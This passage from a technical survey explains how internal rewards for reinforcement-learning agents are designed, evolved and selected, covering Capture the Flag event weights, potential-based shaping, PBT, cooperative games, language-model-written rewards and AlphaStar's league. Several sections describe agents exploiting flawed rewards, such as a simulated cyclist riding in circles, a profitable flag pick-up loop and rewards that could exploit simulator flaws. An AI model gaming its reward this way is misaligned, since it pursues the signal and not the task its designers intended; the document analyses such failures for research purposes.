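The evaluation network corresponds to the event weights in Capture the Flag, and survival corresponds to winning. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, argued that learning cannot make an animal better adapted unless the animal has an innate way to evaluate how its actions affect its reproductive fitness. Pain is one example, since many things that injure an animal also hurt, and animals tend to avoid them. They concluded that this "motivation system" must evolve along with the behaviours it evaluates.

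An evolved evaluation can still be wrong. A creature that flees predators by instinct loses little if its evaluation network rates them as harmless, so selection is unlikely to correct the error. Something similar could happen in Capture the Flag, where an agent that has copied a skilled network could play well despite a poor event weight until further training changed its policy.

### The optimal reward problem

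Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the search for a good reward into a formal problem. A designer fixes a learning program, a range of environments and a measure of success called fitness. The best reward is the one whose trained agent achieves the highest fitness on average:

r* = argmax over r in R of E[ F(h) ], where h is the history of A(r) in M

A is the learning program, and A(r) is that program learning from reward r. R is the set of rewards the designer is willing to consider. M is an environment drawn at random from the chosen range, h is the history of everything that happens during the agent's lifetime in M, and F(h) is the fitness of that history. E is an average over environments and chance events.

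For Capture the Flag, F is whether the agent's team wins, M covers the maps and the other players, and R contains every reward table that uses the researchers' thirteen events and fixed signs. But in the formula, every agent starts from scratch and only the reward carries over, whereas PBT also passes on the trained network. Fitness in the formula can also cover an agent's whole life, including its time as a beginner, while PBT compares agents on their current strength.

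In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out that the best reward in R, the set of candidate rewards, always achieves at least as much fitness as a reward for fitness itself. This is true by definition if R contains that direct reward. In Capture the Flag, R did not contain it, because no table of event weights rewards winning itself. The best possible table could therefore have been worse than the win signal, although agents trained on the match result alone learned nothing and so were easy to outperform.

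Singh and colleagues used small simulated worlds to test whether the best reward would differ from fitness. In one, an agent moved around a grid of 36 squares divided by walls into four rooms. One corner had food and another had water. The agent's fitness went up by one for every step on which it was not hungry, and a meal satisfied its hunger for only one step. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After a drink, the agent had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again on each step.

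The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which could depend only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. Agents had 75,000 steps to learn where the food and water were and to eat as often as possible. The best reward function was:

| State of the agent | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1.0 |
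| Not hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 |

Since the agents were hungry most of the time, the 0.04 difference between the first two rows matters most. It works as a penalty for being thirsty, even though thirst is not part of the fitness measure. Every reward function that beat the best food-only reward had such a penalty. The size of the penalty also mattered, since some rewards produced agents that were hardly ever thirsty but spent so much time drinking that they ate too little.

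Another world had two boxes in place of the food and water. A closed box contained food, which escaped unless the agent ate it on the step after opening the box. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so agents could not gain any fitness during that time. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 when it had just opened a box and −0.05 otherwise. Agents trained on it practised opening boxes while there was nothing to eat, and as soon as food appeared they ate at a nearly constant rate. When food appeared, agents with the best food-only reward still had to learn that opening boxes led to it.

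In the food-and-water world, agents did very poorly with a reward that was positive for eating and zero for everything else. Replacing the zero with a small negative number helped a great deal, although adding the same constant to every reward does not change which behaviour is best in the long run. Singh and colleagues think the penalty encourages exploration. When every ordinary step carries a small penalty, actions the agent has already tried come to look worse than those it has not, so it keeps trying new ones. Two rewards with the same best policy can therefore differ greatly in how well an agent learns that policy.

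### Limited learners

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) proposed a general explanation for these results, which is that a separate reward helps because the agent has some limitation, such as being unable to plan far ahead or see everything that matters. The best reward makes up for the limitation, so its form depends on what the limitation is.

Their clearest test used a simulated bird looking for worms in three dead-end corridors. The bird could see the worm and learned to predict the results of its own moves, but it could plan only a set number of steps ahead. The worm could be up to eight steps away. A bird that planned three steps ahead and earned reward only for eating had no basis for choosing between moves when the worm was further off, so it wandered at random. The researchers then allowed the reward to include a bonus for actions the bird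 had not taken recently from its current square, which led it to search the corridors systematically. At some planning depths, this bonus helped the bird at least as much as planning two more steps ahead.

The benefit disappeared at both extremes of planning ability. A bird that could not plan moved randomly whatever its reward, and one that could plan eight steps ahead already behaved optimally when rewarded only for eating.

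Sorg and colleagues then tested simulated birds that could plan any number of steps ahead but had an inaccurate model of their surroundings. The table shows meals per 1,000 steps.

| Limitation | Random moves | Reward for eating only | Best reward found | Reference agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bird sees the worm only when on the same square | 6.0 | 0.009 | 74.5 | 115.3 |
| The bird cannot tell two dark squares apart | 4.4 | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
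| The bird does not connect the direction of the wind with the worm's position | 1.8 | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

The reference agent in the first row kept track of where it had already looked. The reference agents in the other two rows did roughly as well as any agent could.

In the first of these worlds, the bird expected worms to be where it had found them before, and got stuck. When rewarded only for eating, it did much worse than a bird moving at random. The best reward again favoured actions the bird had not taken recently. In the world with the dark room, a bird rewarded for eating kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. The best reward penalised the bird for being in places where its predictions were often wrong, so it took the long way round.

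The best reward for the dark room also worked well in the windy world (78.2 meals), and the best reward for the windy world worked just as well in the dark room. This suggests that the rewards found by the search compensated for a general weakness in the learner and did not depend on the details of a particular map.

These experiments probably overstate the benefit somewhat. The researchers compared the best rewards with conventional agents whose other settings were fixed in advance, because finding the best settings was not feasible. Better settings might have closed part of the gap without changing the reward. The researchers did vary one such setting, how finely the agent divided up the range of positions and speeds, in acrobot, a standard problem in which an agent must swing up a two-jointed arm. Rewarding the agent for the height of the arm's tip often helped more than changing that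 setting.

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limitations would gain nothing from a separate reward, so the benefit should shrink as agents become more capable. Singh and colleagues quote a similar view about people from Samuelson and Swinkels. In their view, someone who fully understood how the world works would leave the most descendants by caring only about leaving descendants, but everyone else benefits, in evolutionary terms, from also caring about food and sex.

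The Capture the Flag agents were limited in that they started with random networks and their discount factor gave almost no weight to anything more than half a minute away. If the conjecture is right, evolved weights should help less when agents have a longer horizon or a better memory. The published comparisons cannot show whether they do, because the researchers tried the two-speed memory only with evolved weights, not with Quake's points. AlphaStar fits the prediction because it learned from an undiscounted match result after imitating human players, but the two systems differ in too many other ways for this to count as a test.

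### The shaping theorem

More capable learners are also better at finding unintended ways to earn a reward. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives the example of a cyclist who moves along a line of positions towards a goal. The cyclist loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds a reward of 3 for each move in the right direction. Moving forward now earns a net 2 points and moving back loses 1, so the cyclist gains 1 point by going forward and back. With no discount or time limit, repeating this forever is worth more than reaching the goal.

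In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add rewards without this risk. The designer gives each state s a number, Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the discounted change in potential:

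F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the potential goes up by 3 with each position on the cyclist's line. A move forward still earns an extra 3, but a move back now loses an extra 3, so going forward and back gives a total reward of −2, as it did before the designer added anything. Under the shaping theorem, adding the potential-based term F to any reward leaves the best policies unchanged.

The reason is that nearly all the potentials cancel. Over n steps, the added rewards come to

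F(s₀, s₁) + γF(s₁, s₂) + … + γⁿ⁻¹F(sₙ₋₁, sₙ) = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of each state along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and the sum depends only on the starting state, the final state and the number of steps. With a discount factor below 1, the remaining term γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks towards zero as the number of steps n grows. Every policy's return then changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so their ranking stays the same. In a match that ends, the final state must have a potential of zero for this to hold.

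Ng and colleagues also proved that potential-based rewards are the only added rewards guaranteed to preserve the best policies without further assumptions about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem to the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) extends it to games with several players. In these games, adding a potential-based reward does not change the Nash equilibria, which are the combinations of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own.

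### A loop with the flag

Event weights do not have this form. Suppose an agent's table gives 1 for picking up the opposing flag and −0.5 for being tagged while carrying it. The agent picks up the flag at the opposing base, an opponent tags the agent, and the agent goes back to its own base. The opponents return their flag. The score, the flags and the players are now as they were, but the agent has earned 0.5 from the pickup and the tag. The table also penalizes the agent when the opponents return their flag, but the agent still gains reward overall if that penalty is smaller than 0.5.

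Because the match clock has advanced, it is fairer to compare this agent with one that stood in its base for the same time. Both begin and end in the same state after the same number of steps. A potential-based reward would have to give both agents the same total, but the event weights give the first 0.5 and the second nothing. Wiewiora (2003) describes the general rule that an agent can never gain net reward from potential-based shaping by going through a cycle of states.

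The round looks even better at the pick-up because the later penalty is discounted. If the tag comes five seconds after the pick-up, the agent's discount factor reduces the penalty from 0.5 to about 0.24.

If having the flag had a potential of 1 and the discount factor were 0.99, the agent would receive a reward of 0.99 for picking up the flag, −0.01 on every further step it held the flag, and −1 when it no longer had it. A table of event weights cannot reproduce these rewards, because it assigns none to the steps between events.

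A profitable loop may not be the agent's best option, however. An agent carrying the flag immediately loses 0.5 if it is tagged. If the next pick-up is fifteen seconds away, it is worth only about 0.10 at the time of the tag, so an agent that can keep the flag has no incentive to give it up. The loop is more of a trap for agents that can reach the flag but cannot escape with it, because each failed raid still earns more than staying at home.

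Selection on wins can remove the habit because an agent's rating does not depend on its internal reward. If an agent keeps raiding without ever capturing the flag, its team will usually win less often than teams whose members do capture it. As its rating falls, the agent becomes more likely to copy a stronger one. If it does, it loses both the habit and the weights that encouraged it. Random changes to the weights can also help. For example, four reductions of 20% take the weight on pick-ups from 1 to 0.41, below the penalty for being tagged.

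This works only if the loop makes the agent lose matches. If the whole population repeats the same loop, an agent with better weights will not gain a higher rating until it starts to win. A loop that rarely affects the result could survive for a long time. The shaping theorem rules out such loops from the beginning, whereas selection can remove them only after they lead to losses.

### Why potentials are not always enough

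Singh and colleagues explain in their longer article that potential-based rewards cannot make up for an agent's limitations. These rewards keep the best policies unchanged, but that is of little use to an agent that will never reach those policies. Singh and colleagues also cite Wiewiora's result that adding a potential-based reward is equivalent to giving the agent different initial estimates of how much its actions are worth. Further learning gradually wipes out the effect of those estimates.

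In the world where the boxes stayed empty for 10,000 steps, a temporary incentive to open them might have worn off before any food appeared. The bird that could not see distant worms had to keep searching its whole life. Both agents needed a reward that permanently changed their behaviour, which potential-based rewards are designed not to do.

Choosing a good potential is also difficult. Klassen points out that learning becomes easy if the potential of each state equals the return that the best policy would get from there. In Capture the Flag, setting that potential would require knowing how likely a team of ideal players was to win from any position, which is close to knowing how to play the game. A rough estimate can still help, and Ng and colleagues showed how to build potentials from the distance to a goal or the number of subgoals completed.

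### Learning rewards by gradient

Singh and colleagues found their rewards by trying thousands of them, which would not be feasible for a reward with many adjustable numbers. PBT also relies on trial and selection. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) introduced a more direct method. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) extended it in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* so that new agents could learn from the same reward.

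The method makes use of the fact that each update to a policy is itself a calculation involving the internal reward. If θ stands for the numbers in the policy network and η for the numbers that define the reward, an update produces a new policy, θ′, that depends on η. The researchers can therefore work out how a small change to the reward would have changed the policy, and how that would have changed the return on the actual task, G:

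dG/dη = dG/dθ′ × dθ′/dη

This gives the outer loop a direction in which to adjust the reward, which PBT lacks. The calculation becomes impractical over a lifetime of thousands of updates, so Zheng and colleagues stopped it after a limited number of updates and trained another network to estimate the return from the rest of the agent's life.

The 2018 version learned a reward for one task during one agent's lifetime and evaluated it by the return from single episodes. In the later version, each lifetime began with a new agent that had a random policy and a randomly drawn task. This version evaluated the reward by the agent's total return over that lifetime, so the reward had to be useful to untrained agents. A neural network computed the reward from the agent's whole history, not only its latest step.

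In one experiment, agents had to find an invisible goal that stayed in the same place for a lifetime of 200 episodes. The learned reward encouraged them to visit places they had not been to and, once they had found the goal, to go straight back to it in later episodes. In another experiment, the agent had to collect a key before it could open any of three boxes. Agents trained on the task's reward did not learn to open a box, but agents trained on the learned reward explored nearly optimally.

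The learned reward could also prepare agents for a change. In a task where two objects swapped values every 250 episodes, the reward began to penalise an agent's current habit a few episodes before the swap. The agent's choices became more varied, and it adapted quickly when the values swapped.

These rewards worked much less well without access to the agent's history. The event weights in Capture the Flag did not use this history, so an agent received the same reward for its first pick-up as for its thousandth. PBT could still change the weights during training, which may have partly made up for this.

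Zheng and colleagues then tested whether their learned rewards would help other kinds of agent. They trained some new agents with the left-right and up-down controls reversed, and others that could also move diagonally. The learned reward helped both, because it depended on what happened to the agent rather than on the action it chose. It also helped agents that used Q-learning, a different algorithm from the one used to develop the reward.

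The comparison included two methods that pass on a policy instead of a reward. MAML learns a starting policy that can adapt to a new task after a few updates, and RL² trains a network that adapts as it gains experience. Both did well from the beginning on the original kind of task, since their agents already knew how to move around. RL² did better on it than agents trained on the learned reward, although those agents eventually came close. Both policy methods did poorly when the controls were reversed.

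These experiments all used small grid worlds, and the researchers do not claim that a reward is generally the best place to store what a system has learned. They describe a reward as capturing "what" an agent should try to do and a policy as capturing "how" to do it. In Capture the Flag, PBT copied both at once.

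## How the selection rule decides which internal rewards survive

Jaderberg and colleagues kept the event weights of the Capture the Flag agents that won. Other researchers have evolved rewards by selecting on each agent's own income, a group's total income, a separate task score, or how well an agent learned the reward itself. Different kinds of reward survived in these systems, partly because the selection rules differed and partly because each system limited which rewards could arise.

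### Selecting on match results in football

In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019), Liu, Lever and colleagues adapted the Capture the Flag method to simulated football. They trained 32 agents in two-against-two matches. Each player had a round body with two fixed arms and could accelerate, turn and jump. A match ended with the first goal or after 45 seconds.

An agent's internal reward was a weighted sum of several simpler rewards. Each of these had its own discount factor as well as its own weight, and PBT could change both:

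J_inner = E[ Σⱼ αⱼ · (rⱼ,₀ + γⱼ·rⱼ,₁ + γⱼ²·rⱼ,₂ + …) ]

Here αⱼ is the weight on reward j, γⱼ is its discount factor, and rⱼ,ₜ is the amount the agent receives from it at step t. With separate discount factors, an agent can discount small, frequent rewards steeply and a distant goal only slightly. The players acted twenty times a second, so a goal ten seconds away was 200 steps ahead. A discount factor of 0.99 would leave 13% of its value, and 0.999 would leave 82%. In Capture the Flag, every event had the same fixed factor.

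The adjustable rewards also included the result of the match, which the Capture the Flag tables left out. Liu and colleagues report that agents' internal rewards at first favoured short-term individual rewards and later gave relatively more weight to the result. Over the same period, the agents progressed from moving at random to chasing the ball and then to playing as a team. So when winning is one of the candidate rewards, selection on winning can move agents towards learning from it directly. This fits Sorg and colleagues' conjecture that capable agents have less need for a separate reward. But agents copied networks and reward settings together, as in Capture the Flag, so these settings may have spread because strong agents happened to have them.

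An agent could be replaced once its expected win rate against another agent fell below 47%, so even a slightly weaker agent was at risk. To prevent copying too often, the researchers made each new copy wait before it could evolve again or pass on its network.

Whether an agent wins also depends on whom it plays. Among teams they had trained earlier by various methods, Liu and colleagues found three that beat one another in a circle. Team A won or drew 59.7% of its matches against B, B won or drew 71.1% against C, and C won or drew 65.3% against A. The rewards that produced A would spread in a population full of teams like B but die out in one full of teams like C.

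Selection on winning also becomes less effective as the number of weights grows. *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021) describes players with humanlike bodies, trained in a population of 16. When the researchers added rewards meant to encourage teamwork, the players moved and controlled the ball about as well as before, but the ball's average velocity towards the opposing goal was about 30% lower and the teams did worse overall. In principle, PBT should have reduced the weight of any harmful reward. The researchers think that the added rewards conflicted with one another and that 16 agents may have been too few to tune them all.

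### Selecting on individual or group income

*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) used two games in which all five players could do well or badly together, unlike football, where one team's win is the other's loss. In Cleanup, a player earns 1 point for each apple it collects. Apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water source, and cleaning earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and never grow back in a patch that players have stripped bare. Players in both games could also punish one another by tagging, which took 1 point from the tagger and 50 from the target.

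Each agent learned from these points plus an evolved internal reward. A very small neural network calculated the internal reward from how much each of the five players had recently earned or, in another version, how much each expected to earn. This reward could, for example, make an agent value other players' success or dislike earning less than the others. The random changes raised or lowered the network's weights by 0.1, so a weight could change sign, which was impossible in Capture the Flag.

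In the simplest version, each agent had its own reward network and played in random groups, and selection favored the agents that earned the most points. The group's total stayed at zero in Cleanup, as it did for agents without an internal reward. This version helped only moderately in Harvest, where groups without an internal reward earned about 400 points in total, which is what a group gets by grabbing apples as fast as possible.

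A made-up example shows why a reward for helping others is hard to sustain under this rule. Suppose an agent's cleaning produces 20 extra apples, which all five players share equally, but costs that agent 10 apples it could have picked. The group gains 10 apples overall, but the cleaner gets only 4 and ends up 6 worse off, while each of the others gains 4. If training copies the agents with the highest incomes, the reward that led to the cleaning disappears.

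The outcome changes if cleaners play with other cleaners. In a group of five, each receives 20 shared apples and gives up 10, so each earns 10 more than an agent in a group where nobody cleans. Wang and colleagues tested this by ranking agents on recent cooperation and grouping those with similar ranks. For Cleanup, they ranked agents by how long they had spent cleaning in the previous episode. Sorting had no effect on agents without an internal reward, but it led to very high scores when agents had their own reward networks. Cooperation needed both an internal reward that could favour it and a way for cooperative agents to play together.

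The researchers then kept the groups random but evolved the reward networks in a separate population from the policies. For each episode, the system drew one reward network and gave it to all five players. Policies still spread according to individual income, but reward networks spread according to the group's total income. These agents did as well as agents in the sorted groups and agents with a hand-designed reward that penalized inequality.

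It is unclear how much of this improvement came from selecting on the group's total. If all five players share a reward network, their average income is one-fifth of the total, so selecting networks on individual income would favour the same ones on average. Sharing the network may matter more, because it prevents any player from having a more selfish reward than the others. Wang and colleagues do not report a test that separates the two effects.

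Because rewards and policies evolved separately, a reward could not spread just by belonging to a strong agent, as it could in Capture the Flag. Each reward network was paired with many different policies and had to work with all of them.

Which networks survived also depended on the game. In Cleanup, one of the two weights in the final layer fell close to zero. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that it was enough to reward agents whenever other players were rewarded. In Harvest, both weights became large and had opposite signs, which the researchers think may have been needed to stop other players from taking too many apples. The error bands on their score charts show variation among the agents in a population, not among repeated training runs, so it is uncertain how reliably each game would produce the same reward.

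### Selecting programs on a task score

A language model can write a new reward as computer code, so it isn't limited to a fixed list of events as a table of event weights is. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to design rewards for 14 simulated robot tasks. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on each candidate reward. A separate task score, such as the forward speed of a walking robot, then determines whether the reward enters a pool of the best five. The policy never receives the task score during training.

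The language model wrote 16 rewards in each of five rounds. After the first round, it worked from rewards in the pool and followed one of three sets of instructions: try something new, make a good reward more stable, or combine two good rewards. Early rounds focused more on novelty and later ones on refinement. The table compares the best rewards from this process with rewards written by the task designers and with a reward given only for success.

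| Task | Reward for success only | Human-written reward | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1.00 | 6.33 | 7.26 |
| FrankaCabinet | 0.00 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| AllegroHand | 0.06 | 11.37 | 23.45 |
| ShadowHand | 0.05 | 6.94 | 8.96 |

The agents rewarded only for success barely learned, much like the Capture the Flag agents trained on the match result alone. A measure can still be useful for choosing among rewards even if it is nearly useless as a reward itself.

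Selection can favor better rewards only if some candidates score above zero. In one two-handed lifting task, every reward in the first round scored zero, so selection had no basis for choosing among them. Selection could help only after the language model used the failed rewards to write a different kind that worked. The random 20% changes in PBT would be much less likely to produce a new kind of reward that works.

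The number of rewards kept also affects performance. When Chang and colleagues enlarged the pool from five to sixteen, the score on Ant fell from 7.26 to 3.84, which they attribute to the language model building on weaker rewards. With a pool of three, the score was 6.86, and they think the pool had too little variety. Because selection depends only on task score, a reward that led the robot to exploit a flaw in the simulator would also survive if it raised the score.

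Some tasks have no such score. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained language models on creative writing and role-play, using a reward system that changed during training. Every five training steps, an automated designer looked for faults in the current system and could propose alternatives. The old and new versions then scored the same recent responses. A new version replaced the old one if it corrected the fault, left the scores of good responses intact and still distinguished better responses from worse ones.

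This check takes much less compute than training a new policy for every candidate. But it shows only how a reward scores existing responses, whereas the robot experiments tested what a policy learned from the reward. A reward could pass the check and still encourage a new fault, which the designer would have to find in a later round.

### Selecting whatever an agent can learn

Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, removed the outside measure of success. Their Google DeepMind system keeps a population of rewards, each paired with a policy trained on it. A reward survives if its own policy earns more of it than any other policy in the population, and more than a policy that acts at random.

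In each generation, the system trains a new policy from scratch for every new reward. The policies of older rewards stay frozen. The system then scores every policy on every reward and puts the results in a cross-fitness matrix:

F[i, j] = average total of reward j that policy i collects

The invented example below has three rewards for a simulated running robot. Each column compares all the policies on one reward.

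| | Reward for running | Reward for jumping | Reward for crawling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained to run | **100** | 10 | 60 |
| Policy trained to jump | 0 | **40** | 0 |
| Policy trained to crawl | 50 | 0 | **48** |
| Random policy | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The rewards for running and jumping survive because their own policies, in bold, score highest in their columns. The crawling policy crawls far better than chance, but its reward is eliminated because the running policy scores higher on it, at 60. The running policy may score well because the crawling reward also increases with speed. If the crawling policy had trained for longer and reached 65, its reward would have survived.

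Larger rewards have no advantage under this rule. Multiplying the crawling reward by ten would turn its column into 600, 0, 480 and 100, and the running policy would still come first.

The rule would also reject very little if training were perfect. Each policy would earn as much of its own reward as possible, so no other policy could score higher on that reward, and every reward would pass the first test. The only rewards to fail would be those on which no policy could score higher than one acting at random. In practice, the rule removes rewards that are too hard to learn in the time available and rewards on which another policy scores higher.

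The system first rescales each column of the matrix so that the lowest-scoring trained policy gets 0 and the highest gets 1. In the example, the rows become (1, 0.25, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.8). It then calculates two measures. "Specialist quality" is the average score of the policies on their own rewards, here (1 + 1 + 0.8) / 3 ≈ 0.93. "Behavioural diversity" is the average cosine distance between rows, which is 0 when two policies have the same pattern of scores and 1 when they score on no rewards in common. The distance is 0.04 between running and crawling, 0.83 between running and jumping, and 1 between jumping and crawling, for an average of 0.62.

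One language model, the Planner, receives the matrix and both measures. It sets the number of new rewards, selects up to three surviving rewards as parents for each, and writes instructions for a second language model, the Mutator, which writes the code. If diversity is low and quality is high, the instructions specify more radical changes.

Bolouri and colleagues ran the system in a small card game and with three simulated bodies: a cart balancing a pole, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged "cheetah". In the card game, the agent could hold one card and place others in three positions on a table. The surviving rewards included one for putting cards in ascending order and one for placing matching cards on either side of a different card. The cheetah learned to crawl, to jump on the spot and to gallop backwards. One of the cart's rewards was for moving steadily with the pole hanging down,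 which counts as failure in the usual version of the task.

In one run of the card game, a policy trained on a reward for arithmetic patterns also scored highest on four other rewards, including the one for ascending order. All four disappeared, even though policies had learned them successfully. New rewards later restored the variety.

### What the Habitats results show

The researchers compared the full system with two simpler versions. In one, the language model wrote each new reward without earlier survivors as parents. In the other, it altered survivors without a Planner to guide it. The table gives the diversity of the final populations, averaged over three runs.

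| Environment | New rewards without parents | Altered survivors, no Planner | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Cart and pole | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Hopper | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Cheetah | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Average | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.38 |

Specialist quality was similar for the full system and the version without a Planner, at 0.85 and 0.82. But all three versions used the same survival rule, so the comparison measures the effect of the Planner, not the rule. The Planner received the diversity score and instructions to respond when it was low, so the increase in diversity is not very surprising. Each population also measured diversity with its own rewards, which makes comparisons between populations less exact.

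The variety depended heavily on the language model. In the card game, final diversity was 0.49 with Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.38 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 with Gemini 4 Argon. Prompts probably influenced the results too. Bolouri and colleagues call the backward gallop their clearest example of an evolved behaviour, but the cheetah description they gave the language models lists running backward as one of its example goals. The idea for that reward may therefore have come from the prompt, although the survival rule decided whether it stayed.

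A second experiment is a fairer comparison because the researchers tested the policies on ten card tasks they had fixed before evolution began. They took 15 frozen policies from each final population and trained a new policy to choose which of the 15 would act at every step. They compared this new policy with an agent trained directly on the task for 20,000 episodes, counting a tie as half a win.

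| Training on the new task | New rewards without parents | Altered survivors, no Planner | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 episodes | 36.7% | 48.3% | 46.7% |
| 10,000 episodes | 46.7% | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| 20,000 episodes | 46.7% | 56.7% | 61.7% |

The collection from the full system therefore did better than direct training with half as many episodes on the new task. However, the difference between 61.7% and 53.3% is less than one task out of ten. On five of the tasks, the full system and the directly trained agent tied with an average score of exactly 10. The directly trained agent's scores also do not vary across three seeds, even on tasks where it scored 6.72 or 8.36, which suggests that they may come from a single training run.

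The comparison leaves out the training needed to evolve the policies. The 15 policies had already trained for 20,000 episodes each, or 300,000 in total, not counting the policies that did not survive. That training may be worthwhile if people reuse the collection for many tasks, but direct training on one known task takes much less.

### Rewards that pay off late

The timing of selection can matter as much as the measure. Suppose one set of event weights helps an agent win 55% of its matches after 1,000 games and 60% after 5,000. With another set, the agent wins 45% and then 70%, because defending takes longer to learn. If PBT compares the agents after 1,000 games, the second set is likely to disappear before its advantage shows.

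Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues studied this kind of greedy selection in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025). They tuned the learning rate and a setting that encourages varied actions, so their results are only indirect evidence about rewards. Lowering the learning rate often improves performance immediately by refining what an agent already does, but it makes better strategies harder to find. Agents with higher rates lose the next comparison and get replaced, and the population gets stuck with its current strategies.

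Copying can hurt performance even when there are no settings to tune. The researchers gave every agent the same fixed settings, so that copying could spread only networks. In some tasks, PBT did worse than 32 agents that trained independently, because repeated copying had made its agents too similar.

The remedy divides the 32 agents into four groups of eight. One group compares its agents every million steps, and the others every 10, 25 and 50 million. Weak agents can also copy stronger agents from other groups. An agent that copies from a slower group takes both the network and the settings, while one that copies from a faster group takes only the network and uses the settings of the best agent in its own group. This lets the slow groups benefit from quick progress without adopting settings that may work only in the short term.

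The table shows scores after a billion steps in five simulated movement tasks, each repeated with seven random seeds. In random search, 32 agents kept their initial settings and never copied one another.

| Task | Random search | PBT | Multiple frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
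| Walker2D | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

After 50 million steps on Walker2D, PBT had scored 3,822 and random search 3,309. By the end, PBT had hardly improved, while random search had more than doubled its score. Making comparisons less often also helped PBT in most tasks, but the best interval varied. The new method did about as well as, or better than, every interval Doulazmi and colleagues tried.

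If the same scheme controlled event weights, a slow group could copy the skills of a fast-learning agent without copying its high reward weight for pick-ups. The defensive weights in the example would then have 5,000 games to show any benefit. Nobody appears to have tested this with evolved rewards.

Habitats and the robot experiments avoid early comparisons differently, by training each new policy for a fixed budget before evaluating its reward. A reward that needs more time than the budget allows still fails, and its loss may be more lasting than in PBT. PBT can shrink an event weight early in training and increase it again later, but a discarded program returns only if the language model writes something like it again.

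### One reward under different rules

An internal reward function in Cleanup could reward an agent for every step it spends cleaning and give it nothing for collecting apples. If selection copies agents according to how many apples each one collects, this reward function disappears quickly, because an agent that only cleans collects none. It also fails if all five players share it and selection depends on the group's total, since everyone cleans and nobody collects apples. The group does better when each agent's reward function values both its own apples and other players'.

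Now suppose that two teams compete for the larger harvest, and that agents are copied according to their team's results, as in Capture the Flag. A dedicated cleaner can survive if its teammates pick enough apples, because it gets credit for their success. But as more agents inherit its reward for cleaning, teams end up with too many cleaners and lose, so selection keeps the reward only while it helps teams win.

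Under the Habitats rule, the cleaning reward survives if an agent can learn to clean better than chance, regardless of apples or results. It stays until a policy trained on something else cleans more.

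## Objectives assigned to agents in AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar's agents also trained on differing objectives, but in the version that DeepMind documented most fully, people chose the objectives and kept them fixed. DeepMind presented two versions in 2019. The first, presented in January, had beaten two professional players, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, five games to nil the month before. It played only as Protoss, one of the game's three races, against other Protoss players on a single map. The second, published in *Nature* in October, played all three races on Battle.net, the game's public server, and ranked above 99.8% of rated players.

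### The January version

In January, DeepMind described a league that grew by branching new agents from existing ones, which stayed in the league as frozen opponents. An agent's objective might be to beat one specific competitor, or it might include building more of a particular unit. A reward for building units resembles the internal rewards in Capture the Flag, because units matter only if they help the agent win.

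DeepMind added that these objectives changed during training. In a caption, it wrote that the settings behind each agent's objective "may be adapted", along with the agent's chances of meeting each opponent. The caption omits what prompted a change and how much an extra unit was worth compared with a win. The January league selected objectives much as PBT selected event weights if the system kept the objectives of agents that won and altered the others, but not if engineers adjusted the settings by hand or on a schedule.

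In February 2019, Irpan's *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2* summarised the method as population-based training in which agents had slightly different reward functions and some were rewarded for exploiting specific agents. He relied on public material, found most of the details vague, and could not find out how many agents had trained at once.

DeepMind promised a full technical description in a journal, but the *Nature* paper describes a redesigned league. Its only paragraph on the December matches mainly covers how the earlier version observed and controlled the game. A DeepMind patent application, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Matchmaking Policies* (2021), is the most likely source of further detail. It claims priority from 24 January 2019, the day of the first post. Neither that post nor the *Nature* paper reports how agents with a unit-building objective performed, so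 the January version is weak evidence about the effects of such objectives.

### Three roles in the published league

In the *Nature* version, Vinyals and colleagues replaced the individual objectives with three roles. Main agents were the agents they meant to use after training. Main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the current main agents, and league exploiters looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league. Twelve agents trained at once, and the system regularly saved frozen copies of them, called players, as future opponents. Over 44 days, the league created almost 900 players.

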